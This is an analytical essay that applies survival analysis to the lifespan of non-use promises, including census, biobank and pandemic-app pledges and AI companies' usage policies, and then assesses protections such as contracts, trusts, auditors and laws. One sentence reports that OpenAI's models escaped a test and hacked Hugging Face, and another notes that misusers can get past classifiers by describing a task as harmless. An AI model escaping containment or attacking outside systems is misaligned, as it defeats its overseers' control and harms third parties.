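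A new Conservative government ended the duty to carry a card on 21 February 1952, and the Act itself ended on 22 May, according to *National Registration Act 1939*. Egan (2014), in *Harry Willcock*, says the case helped bring about abolition. Bellamy, in *Why no population register in peacetime?*, studied the files of all the departments involved and stresses money and organisation instead. Her account fits the dates better, because an official committee was reviewing the register in November 1949, a year before Muckle stopped Willcock. Agar reports that the register cost £800,000 a year and that even officials who supported it valued its benefits at between £522,000 and £722,000. The judgment changed how the police behaved, but the card was probably vulnerable mostly because it did not pay for itself.

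Some of the wartime identity card system survived, so the state no longer needed the card itself, at least for the NHS. Agar points out that the NHS made its central register by copying the wartime one, and according to Mathieson, the identity numbers became NHS numbers.

### How well does the ratchet fit?

| Emergency | How quickly the limit gave way | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 (US census) | Under four months | Nothing in law after March 1947 |
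| Murder of Anna Lindh, 2003 | Weeks | Access to a suspect's sample by court order |
| Tsunami, 2004 | 15 days | Nothing after June 2006, then a wider permanent rule from 2023 |
| 11 September 2001 (education surveys) | 45 days | The whole exception |
| Second World War (British card) | Gradually, to 39 agencies by 1950 | The NHS register and numbers |

Only the British card ended up as Higgs's hypothesis predicts, with some of the added uses gone and others still there. Even then, the uses were not cut back until seven years after the fighting stopped, and they kept growing in the meantime. The exception for education surveys never shrank, census confidentiality was fully restored, and the pandemic apps in Australia and Singapore left almost no data behind.

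Higgs never claimed that his hypothesis had no exceptions, but it would be more useful if it indicated when to expect them. These cases suggest that it matters who has to act for emergency powers to end. The wartime census law and the Swedish tsunami law expired unless legislators voted to renew them. The British Act continued until the government declared the emergency over, and the government found the cards convenient. Section 508 had no end date. An expiry date may partly reflect what legislators already intended, since those who mean to give up a power are more willing to set one.

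Sweden's 2023 rule is the best evidence for Higgs's view that a crisis changes what people later accept. The objection about trends applies here too, because the government had ordered a general review of the biobank law in 2016, mainly to help patients, health services and research (Regeringen, *En ändamålsenlig reglering för biobanker*, 2016), and the police need to identify bodies outside emergencies too. But the new rule gives the forensic board and the police access and waives consent, just as the emergency law did. Lawmakers probably found it easier to extend that precedent than to create a new exception.

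### Sudden exceptions and slow spread

Gradual expansion of use in ordinary times has permanently undone more of these promises than emergencies have. American agencies adopted the Social Security number for convenience, India made Aadhaar compulsory through ordinary laws, and AI companies dropped several of their bans in routine revisions. The lasting losses that clearly began with an emergency are the education surveys, the Lindh exception and perhaps the Swedish rule on identifying the dead.

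Newborn blood samples can also be put to new uses without a disaster. In Texas, the state health department gave 800 of them to an armed forces laboratory to help build a national DNA database for missing persons and cold cases. *If you build it, they will come* reports that this came to light in 2009 during a lawsuit. In Sweden, Regeringen's *Vissa ändringar som gäller PKU-biobanken* (2019) proposed screening for more kinds of disease and adding children born abroad. Those changes were only for medical purposes and went openly through parliament, so they broke no promise.

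An emergency exception usually has a date and a stated reason, so opponents know what to challenge once the danger has passed. The British register began with three purposes and ended up with 39 users without any such exception.

Ordinary times also last much longer than emergencies, so a simple count of losses understates how dangerous an emergency is. Suppose emergencies take up a share *e* of the years and account for a share *k* of the permanent losses. The risk in an emergency year is then (*k*/*e*) ÷ ((1 − *k*)/(1 − *e*)) times the risk in an ordinary year. If emergencies take up a tenth of the years and account for only a quarter of the losses, an emergency year is still three times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

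## How long do the promises last when all the cases are put together?

Seventeen of the promises have dates firm enough to compare. The estimated median time is seven years to a first exception and about 20 years to a formal end, after accounting for promises still in force. Both figures come from well-known cases, and a handful of overlooked promises could change the seven-year figure a great deal.

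### The seventeen promises

The table lists the promises by how long each went without an exception. The figures in brackets give a promise's age in years. A plus sign means the event had not happened by 5 December 2026, or by the earlier date shown, so the figure is a minimum. If a body dropped a promise that had no known exception, both columns show the same date.

| Promise | Start | First exception | Formal end | Form | Holder | Cause of first exception |
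|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEDmatch: police search only profiles whose owners opt in | May 2019 | July 2019 (0.2) | None by July 2020 (1.2+) | Published policy | Company | A court warrant |
| Singapore: TraceTogether data only for contact tracing | June 2020 | January 2021 (0.6) | February 2021 (0.7) | Ministers' assurances | Public body | An older police law |
| Sweden: newborn blood samples only for medical purposes | January 2003 | September 2003 (0.7) | July 2023 (20.5) | Statute | Public body | Murder of a minister |
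| Anthropic: no covert surveillance | September 2023 | June 2024 (0.7) | Still in force (3.2+) | Published policy | Company | Government contracts |
| OpenAI: no deliberate domestic surveillance by the Pentagon | March 2026 | None (0.8+) | Still in force (0.8+) | Contract | Company | |
| Anthropic: no political advocacy | September 2023 | September 2025 (2.0) | September 2025 (2.0) | Published policy | Company | Users' complaints |
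| Australia: COVIDSafe data only for contact tracing | April 2020 | None (2.5+) | Kept until deletion, October 2022 (2.5+) | Statute | Public body | |
| Singapore: TraceTogether data to police only for serious crimes | February 2021 | None (3.0+) | Kept until deletion, February 2024 (3.0+) | Statute | Public body | |
| Anthropic: no targeted election campaigns | September 2023 | November 2026 (3.2) | November 2026 (3.2) | Published policy | Company | A yearly revision |
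| Google: no Fitbit health data in advertising | December 2020 | None (6.0+) | Still in force (6.0+) | Commitment to a regulator | Company | |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 (6.7) | February 2025 (6.7) | Published policy | Company | A change of strategy |
| United States: Social Security application details stay with Social Security staff | November 1936 | November 1943 (7.0) | Still in force (90+) | Agency regulation | Public body | Saving money |
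| United States: President Taft's census promise | March 1910 | June 1917 (7.3) | None before a new law in 1929 (19+) | Proclamation | Public body | First World War |
| India: no sharing of Aadhaar fingerprints | 2016 | None (10+) | Still in force (10+) | Statute | Public body | |
| EU: Eurodac fingerprints only for asylum claims | 2003 | July 2015 (12) | July 2015 (12) | EU law | Public body | Demand for police access |
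| United States: census answers only for statistics | 1929 | March 1942 (13) | Still in force (97+) | Statute | Public body | Second World War |
| Germany: toll data only for the toll | 2005 | None (21+) | Still in force (21+) | Statute | Public body | |

Several entries involve a judgement. The census law of 1929 counts as still in force, although the U.S. Congress' *Second War Powers Act* (1942), approved on 27 March 1942, suspended it. Congress ended the suspension on 31 March 1947, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Second War Powers Act*. The Social Security pledge also counts as still in force, because a statute now protects the same information. Its first exception was President Roosevelt's order, which Route Fifty's *@INFO.POLICY* (1999) dates to 22 November 1943. Taft's proclamation drops out of the count in 1929 because Congress replaced it with a stronger promise. Secret or unlawful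 uses do not count as exceptions.

Many other promises have no firm date for when they were made or broken. Nobody has established when OpenAI first banned military use, or when India first said that Aadhaar would be voluntary. American tax confidentiality had exceptions from the start. The courts are still deciding whether the government has broken the 1990 rule on Social Security numbers. The French and British DNA laws limited whose profiles the police could hold, which is not quite a promise about use. Anthropic has banned weapons design since 2023, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has made an exception because they cannot see most of its government contracts.

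### How to count a promise that has not ended

The 11 promises that had a first exception lasted a median of 3.2 years before it. This leaves out the six promises without an exception, including the German toll law, which has lasted at least 21 years. Counting those six as if they ended on the day they were last checked also gives a median of 3.2 years. Both calculations underestimate how long promises last.

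Doctors have the same problem when a trial closes while some patients are still well. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution. A patient is "censored" if observation stopped before the event, so that only a minimum time is known. This can happen because the trial closed, the patient lost touch with the doctors, or something else made further observation impossible. The table has an example of each. OpenAI's clause is still running, the record of GEDmatch's opt-in rule stops in July 2020, and Australia deleted the data that its promise protected.

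Clark and colleagues use a lung cancer trial to show why time matters. In the trial, 81 percent of patients who had only radiotherapy relapsed, compared with 69 percent of those who also had chemotherapy. Those percentages don't show how long the patients stayed well. Half of the first group had relapsed by 232 days, and half of the second by 402 days.

The calculation behind such figures is the Kaplan–Meier method. It divides time into steps, one for each age at which a promise ended. At each step, one works out what share of the promises still under observation survived, and then multiplies the shares together:

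S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for all ending times tᵢ ≤ t

Here S(t) is the estimated probability that a promise lasts longer than t years. At each time tᵢ when promises ended, dᵢ is the number that ended and nᵢ is the number still running just before. The symbol ∏ means the terms are multiplied together.

The first three steps, using first exceptions as the endings, are:

1. At 0.2 years GEDmatch's rule had its exception, out of 17 promises. S = 1 − 1/17 = 0.94.
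2. At 0.6 years the assurances about TraceTogether gave way, out of the 16 left. S = 0.94 × (1 − 1/16) = 0.88.
3. At 0.7 years the Swedish law and Anthropic's surveillance ban both had exceptions, out of 15. S = 0.88 × (1 − 2/15) = 0.76.

That leaves 13 promises. OpenAI's clause leaves the calculation at 0.8 years because it is only nine months old and its future is unknown. It did not end, so S stays at 0.76. But the next step, at 2.0 years, starts with 12 promises, which gives 0.76 × (1 − 1/12) = 0.70. The clause helped keep the estimate up during the steps it survived, but it is not counted in the later ones.

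| Age in years | Promises still running just before | First exceptions | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 2.0 | 12 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3.2 | 9 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 6.7 | 7 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 7.0 | 6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 7.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 |

The median is 7.0 years, the age at which S(t) first falls to a half or below. The bottom rows are unreliable because so few promises remained. Only two were still running without an exception just before 13 years, so the wartime suspension of census confidentiality alone halved S(t).

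### Why the rules outlive the limits

The same calculation with formal ends gives a median of 20.5 years. Only six of the 17 promises had formally ended. S(t) is 0.58 after 12 years, and it falls below a half only because Sweden replaced its biobank law in 2023. Whether that replacement ended the promise is debatable, since the main relevant change was a wider exception for identifying the dead. If it doesn't count, the median can't be estimated, because S(t) stays above a half throughout the observation period.

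The gap of 13 years or more comes from promises that gained an exception while their original text stayed in place. Five of the 11 promises with an exception have no known formal end: GEDmatch's rule, Anthropic's surveillance ban, the Social Security pledge, Taft's proclamation and the census law. The Swedish law gained an exception within a year but remained in force for two decades. The other five formally ended at the same time as their first exception or within about a month of it.

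Officials seldom need to repeal a promise to do what it forbids. They can add an exception for the use they want, whereas repeal would lose them the trust they still get from the rest of the promise. The fact that a promise is still in force is therefore weak evidence that it has been kept.

Measuring how long a promise lasts by its first exception is harsh, though, because it counts a court order for one murder suspect's blood sample the same as Google's deletion of its whole list. Most Swedes with samples in the biobank have lost very little since 2003. How much of a promise survives an exception depends on how many people the exception affects, and neither median measures that.

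### Form, holder and emergency

The next table counts first exceptions by the form of the promise and by who held the data or technology. Older promises have had more time for an exception to occur, so the last column adjusts for this by dividing the total time the promises ran without an exception by the number of exceptions.

| Group | Promises | With a first exception | Years of running time per exception |
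|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance, proclamation or published policy | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Agency regulation | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Contract, or commitment to a regulator | 2 | 0 | None in 7 years |
| Statute or EU law | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| | | | |
| Company | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Public body | 10 | 6 | 13 |

All seven promises that rested only on someone's word or a published page have had an exception. Of the seven written into statutes or EU law, four have had none, but two of those four covered pandemic apps whose data existed for three years or less.

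Public bodies appear to keep promises longer than companies, but in these cases the form of a promise matters more than who made it. Seven of the public bodies' ten promises were in statutes or EU law, and none of the companies' were. The two public promises without legal force, Taft's and the one about TraceTogether, both had exceptions, as did all five of the companies' published policies. The two company promises that an outside party can enforce have had no exceptions, though OpenAI's is very new.

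Emergencies caused three of the 11 first exceptions. Two were to American census promises during the world wars, and the third was in Sweden after Anna Lindh's murder. (Roosevelt's 1943 order is not counted because he signed it to save money, although the country was at war.) In all three cases, officials made an exception but left the promise in place. Four of the eight exceptions made in ordinary times ended the promise outright, and Singapore replaced its assurances within about a month. Emergency exceptions may be easier to reverse partly because the old rule still exists. Congress only had to lift the suspension of the census promise in 1947, whereas Google would have to make its promise again to restore its list.

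### How far the sample can mislead

These 17 promises are not a random sample, and famous cases overrepresent failures. To see how much this matters, suppose that some governments and companies have each kept a promise for 20 years without an exception, and that nobody has written about those promises.

| Unnoticed kept promises added | Median time to first exception |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 years |
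| 3 | 7.3 years |
| 5 | 12 years |
| 10 | No median; more than half have had no exception |

These ten cases are a small sample of the world's health registers, library records and pension databases, and they involve promises that became famous. Their seven-year median therefore cannot predict how long a new promise will last. Including lesser-known promises could lengthen the median, while counting secret exceptions would shorten it.

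Survival analysis also assumes that events are independent, but these often were not. Anthropic's three promises were in the same document and came up for revision on the same days. Two rows concern TraceTogether and two concern Google. The 17 rows therefore contain less information than 17 unrelated promises would.

Clark and colleagues also require censoring to be "noninformative", meaning that a case that drops out should be as likely to end later as a case that stays. The pandemic apps probably don't meet this condition. A government that deletes its data on schedule would probably have kept its promise anyway, so when the apps drop out at two and a half or three years, the later steps lose some of the promises that were more likely to last.

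The comparison by form may overstate how much longer a promise would last if the same words were moved into a statute. As with Australia's tracing app, a promise may become law because it has strong support that would have protected it anyway. A company may leave a promise on a web page because it expects to change it.

### National constitutions

Larger studies avoid some of these problems by starting from a complete list. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to identify every national constitution since 1789 and found 792. By the end of 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82. The other 192 were still in force and so counted as censored. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that about 7 percent of constitutions last less than two years, half have ended by age 18, and 19 percent reach 50. A summary of their later book, *The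 Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

That is close to the 20.5 years for formal ends, but mostly by luck, since a single Swedish law determined the 20.5 figure. How constitutions change is a more useful comparison. Elkins and colleagues distinguish a replacement from an amendment, which follows the constitution's own procedure, and they count only a replacement or suspension as a death. They recorded 1,677 amendments, more than two for every constitution. Amendments usually leave most of the text unchanged. Across 92 features, the correlation between a constitution before and after a year of amendments was 0.98, compared with 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement.

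A small amendment can still remove the limit that people cared about. In the 15 years before the study appeared, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them stand for re-election. Their constitutions survived, but voters who valued the term limits lost them. A term limit closely resembles a non-use promise because both forbid powerful people from doing something at the moment they most want to do it.

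The study also found that constitutions that are easy to amend last longer, with an estimated 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for those that are hard to amend. An ambitious president who can change one article has less reason to replace the whole document. Easy amendment may also help the text of a non-use promise survive, but by letting officials remove the part that constrains them. This is roughly what the gap between the two medians shows.

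Unlike a constitution, a non-use promise can end without being replaced, or become unnecessary when someone deletes the data. A state can hardly do without a basic law, so an old constitution usually ends when a new one replaces it.

### Corporate climate targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from the largest database of companies' climate disclosures, so they did not depend on news coverage to find failures. By 2021, 633 firms (61 percent) had met their targets and 88 (8 percent) had missed them. The other 320 (31 percent) had stopped mentioning their targets without reporting the outcome.

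These vanished targets show how informative censoring can distort a success rate, which is 88 percent if they are left out. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result for some of them from the firms' disclosed emissions, and 63 percent of those would have been missed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 firms failed in all, more than three times the number that reported failing. Some firms had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, so disappearance is not always a bad sign, but it is a worse sign than silence on a neutral subject. The same caution applies when a sentence disappears from an AI company's usage policy.

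The news media covered 48 of the firms that met their climate targets and only three of those that failed, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Müller found the opposite imbalance for election promises. A firm that meets its target can announce it, and all 12 firms that issued a press release about doing so received coverage.

Setting a target earned firms better media sentiment and environmental ratings, and missing it brought no measurable penalty from investors, the media or the rating agencies. A company that expects to be rewarded for making a promise and not penalized for breaking it has little reason to choose its promises carefully. The same could be true of non-use promises.

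The main difference is that an emissions target has a number and a deadline, so in 2021 anyone with the data could say whether a firm had met its target. Nobody can say that a non-use promise without an end date has been kept for good while the data or technology still exists, because it could be broken on any day.

### AI companies' voluntary commitments

Sixteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no tests in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

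A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The study also measures compliance at one moment, so it cannot show how long a commitment lasts. Nearly all the commitments were to do something, such as test models or report their limits, which is easier to check than a promise of non-use. A company can publish its test results, but it has no document that would prove it never helped to build a weapon.

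The commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 come closer. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The second commitment is a conditional promise of non-use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by November 2025. Without one, outsiders cannot tell where a company's limits are or when it has crossed them.

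*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks that companies did publish, commitment by commitment. It is the nearest thing yet to a survival study of AI companies' promises. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these additions, 64 percent of substantive changes did not appear clearly in the company's own account of the revision. The figure was 70 percent for weakenings and 52 percent for strengthenings. OpenAI's changelog fits this pattern, since it never mentioned that the company had ended its ban on military use.

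Zhu's counts also allow a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that a revision undoes a given promise. The comparisons began with about 540 commitments, and the next version weakened, removed or moved 230 of them, or 43 percent. At that rate, a commitment would last a little over two revisions on average before one of these changes. But the estimate is probably too high for revisions in general, because the comparisons leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text. Zhu checked one of those separately and found substantive changes to only five of its 61 commitments. The estimate also counts promises that were weakened but not formally ended, which would include a commitment to test a model every six months that was changed to testing it "regularly".

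Most of these commitments are safety standards, which companies have reason to rewrite as testing methods improve. A ban on a purpose needs less updating, so it may survive more revisions. Language models did the initial coding and the reliability checks, and only Zhu checked the coding by hand. The checks shifted the percentages by a few points but did not reverse the finding that most changes were weakenings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without a clear justification. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind. A public explanation lets critics respond to the company's reasons, but it doesn't change the date on which a survival table records the promise as ending.

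## What would make an AI developer's promise last longer?

All five promises that rested only on a company's published policy had an exception within seven years, and AI developers would find it hard to do better. A census office usually needs a vote of the legislature before it can open its records, but a developer can rewrite its own usage policy. Unlike a census office, a developer also has competitors, so if it turns down a customer, it may lose the work to a firm that has promised less. Developers also sell to governments, which can press them harder than any other customer can. Developers can adopt several protections, but each leaves somebody able to undo the promise.

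### Dated versions and notice

The easiest protection is for a developer to keep every version of its policy online with a date, announce changes in advance, and quote any ban it is about to delete. OpenAI and Anthropic already give about a month's notice. Quoting the deleted words would matter more, because OpenAI never mentioned in its changelog that it had ended its ban on military use. A developer that took these steps could still drop any promise, but its employees and customers would know beforehand and have time to object.

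OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, which its usage policy now incorporates, are less open. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular government projects to build up "case law", as in a common law system. It plans to share these precedents "with the company" and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles "directly", but does not say to whom. Judges' precedents constrain later judges largely because anyone can read them and point out an inconsistency. If only OpenAI's staff can read its precedents, outsiders cannot tell whether a new approval is consistent with earlier ones.

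### Contracts that fix the rules

A contract can preserve a limit after the law or the developer's policy changes. OpenAI believes its Pentagon contract does this by referring to the rules on surveillance and weapons "as they exist today", though most of the published clauses don't include a date. Copying the text of each rule into the contract would be safer, because that would make clear which version applies.

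But a contract that writes in today's law also writes in its gaps. Singapore's police obtained TraceTogether data under a power that already existed when ministers promised to use the data only for contact tracing. To prevent this, a contract would have to state that the limit holds even where the law permits the use, as Australia's statute on its tracing app did. An "all lawful purposes" clause instead allows any use the law permits.

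The two parties can always agree to a weaker contract, and a government with other business to offer can push for one. Enforcement is also difficult. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon violated it, but a developer may hesitate to lose a whole contract over one misuse. A right to suspend a single office's access would be easier to use. The public also has to take much of this on trust, because OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal when The Intercept (2026) examined it.

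### Technical limits

When a model runs only on the developer's servers, classifiers can check each request and block it or alert staff if they detect signs of a forbidden use. The customer cannot switch the classifiers off, so this protection does not depend on the customer's honesty.

The developer can adjust these safeguards, however. Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with altered safeguards. That is sensible, because people who defend computer networks need to study attacks, but it means the model can still do what the safeguards block. Monitoring may also be weakest where it matters most. OpenAI accepts in its principles that some government work will take place in "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited". It adds that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate official can oversee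 their use, which shifts oversight from OpenAI to its government customer.

Someone who wants to misuse a model can also get past a classifier by describing the task as something harmless, much as the health office in Mainz got access to the Luca guest list by inventing an infection.

### Boards, trusts and charters

Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Under American law, the directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The purpose is usually too broad to rule out a particular use, and only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue directors for neglecting it.

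Some developers also give people without a financial interest a say in who sits on the board. Under the plan that Anthropic announced in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually choose most of its directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business.

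These arrangements have not protected usage policies so far. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI when the company deleted "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024. Two months earlier, that board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trust already existed when the company loosened its rules on political campaigning, though the trustees may have thought the changes wise.

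A trust would protect a promise better if it had a specific power over that promise. For example, the company's charter could list a few banned uses and require the trustees' consent to any change or exception. Even a new chief executive who did not share a predecessor's commitment could not then abandon the promise alone. Shareholders could still amend the charter, but only by a vote.

### Outside auditors

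In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump and promised, among other things, to hire outside auditors. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to the deadlines below, which Stan (2026) takes from a White House statement (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

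| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Its own safety-monitoring staff, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, a first review of compliance by independent board members |

The companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards to be audited against, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She would profit from stricter accreditation, but her question is fair because each company chooses its own auditor. The trustee who monitors Google's commitment on Fitbit data, by contrast, needed the European Commission's approval and reports to it.

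The audits also concern the model itself rather than what customers use it for. According to Duball, the controls should monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" and prevent it from hacking other systems. A company could pass such an audit while letting the police use its model for something its public policy forbids. To protect a non-use promise, an auditor would have to read the private contracts and publish at least the number and type of exceptions. An auditor's report of no exceptions would be much better evidence that the company was keeping its promise than no report at all.

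In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would do it, O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. More than three years later, many of the same companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor.

### Promises made together

A developer that refuses alone may lose a contract without preventing the use, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI within hours. If all the capable developers made the same promise, none would lose business to another by keeping it, and the customer would have no other capable supplier.

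It is hard to get every developer to join a joint promise and stay in it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting that produced the 2026 accord but did not sign it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Signatories can also leave, and each departure gives the others a reason to follow. Competitors who agree not to serve a particular customer may break competition law. A joint promise also does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

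Government backing does not necessarily make a joint promise more durable. Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that built on the companies' commitments, and when Apple joined in July 2024, his administration called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The 2026 accord depends on Trump and the companies keeping their word. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Until Congress does so, a new president could discard the accord as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

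### Laws against misleading the public

American law already punishes some broken promises as deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' details, rented them out, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC objected to the company applying the new policy to information customers had given under the old one.

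That principle helps people whose data a company already holds. It gives much less protection against a change in what customers may do with a model, because a developer that announces today that it will accept military work next month has not lied about what it will do then.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October the FTC sent each company a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to non-use promises, because companies advertise the limits they set on their technology. But the inquiry concerns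 safety incidents, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking a ban on a particular use.

California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled, and the claims concern safety more than forbidden uses.

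An awkward side effect of deception law is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If a developer says "We never help the police identify people in the street," one secret exception exposes it to a lawsuit. Saying "We may approve exceptions" instead would avoid that risk.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may choose much of the content, but they must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether they are following the framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

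The Act therefore makes a company's promise enforceable while it lasts and requires the company to explain any change to it. An early test may come from a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog that accused OpenAI in September 2026 of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That complaint is easy to check because it concerns whether documents were published. A complaint about a secret exception for a government customer would be much harder to prove.

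SB 53 does not cover most of the promises in a usage policy, because it does not count political campaigning or street surveillance as catastrophic risks. During drafting, the legislature also exempted risks from lawful federal activity and statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The exemption for federal activity leaves out the customer most able to pressure a developer. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits, but the final law dropped them (Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*).

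The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. Even if detection were certain (*d* = 1), the maximum penalty for one violation would be only half a percent of a $200 million contract. For *dc* to exceed *g*, as the earlier condition requires, almost all of the deterrent would have to come from damage to the developer's reputation.

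California's SB 53 has nevertheless gained support. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State legislators can repeal or weaken these laws by an ordinary vote, and Congress could override them.

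### Europe's list of banned uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans certain uses, whatever a developer's policy allows. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits practices such as harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build face-recognition databases. For most of these bans, the maximum fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 700 million euros, which is large enough to affect its decision whether to comply. SB 53's penalty is not.

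The ban on identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric features is more limited. It covers real-time identification for law enforcement, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

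A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The police then need advance approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Military, defence and national security uses fall outside the Act, so whether it applies can depend on whether a government describes an operation as policing or as national security.

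This ban also applies to using the system, not to selling it. If the police break the ban, the developer that supplied the model has not necessarily broken it too.

The EU can change Article 5 only through new legislation, which the Commission proposes and the Parliament and member governments must approve. The Commission has to consider every year whether the article's list of bans needs amending. An AI company reviews its own bans about as often but can delete one the day it decides to. Eurodac shows that EU lawmakers can still loosen a restriction for the police, though that took 12 years and a public debate.

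### An example: identifying faces in the street

Suppose a developer wants to promise that nobody will use its models for real-time face identification in public. These systems use street cameras to compare everyone who walks past with a list of wanted people. OpenAI's usage policy already prohibits "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", and Anthropic bans facial recognition that tracks people without their consent.

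The policy line is weak on its own, even if the developer never deletes it. A police force could apply to OpenAI for one of its case-by-case exceptions. OpenAI's principles rule out domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", but a city council might authorise the cameras and limit the list to 500 names. OpenAI could then approve the project without changing its public policy.

Each row of the table adds one protection to the line.

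| Protection | What it adds to the ban | Earlier failure it would have prevented or exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions and notice | The developer quotes any words it will delete, 30 days ahead | OpenAI's unannounced deletion of its military ban |
| Contract | The ban applies even where the law allows the use | Police access to TraceTogether through an older law |
| Technical limits | The model runs only on the developer's servers, with a classifier that looks for street-camera images | Users ignoring the licence of a model they had downloaded |
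| Trust with a veto | Trustees must approve every exception | The Census Bureau's change of side under a new director |
| Outside auditor | Someone independent reads all contracts and reports the exceptions | The Washington census list, which stayed secret for 64 years |
| Joint promise | Competing developers adopt the same ban | The Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI |
| Law | The ban binds the police, whoever owns the developer | Character.AI's sale terms, which free the buyer from the old privacy policy |

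The contract also has to define "real-time". Otherwise the police could store the pictures, wait ten minutes and argue that the ban no longer applied. The AI Act's definition includes short delays to prevent this.

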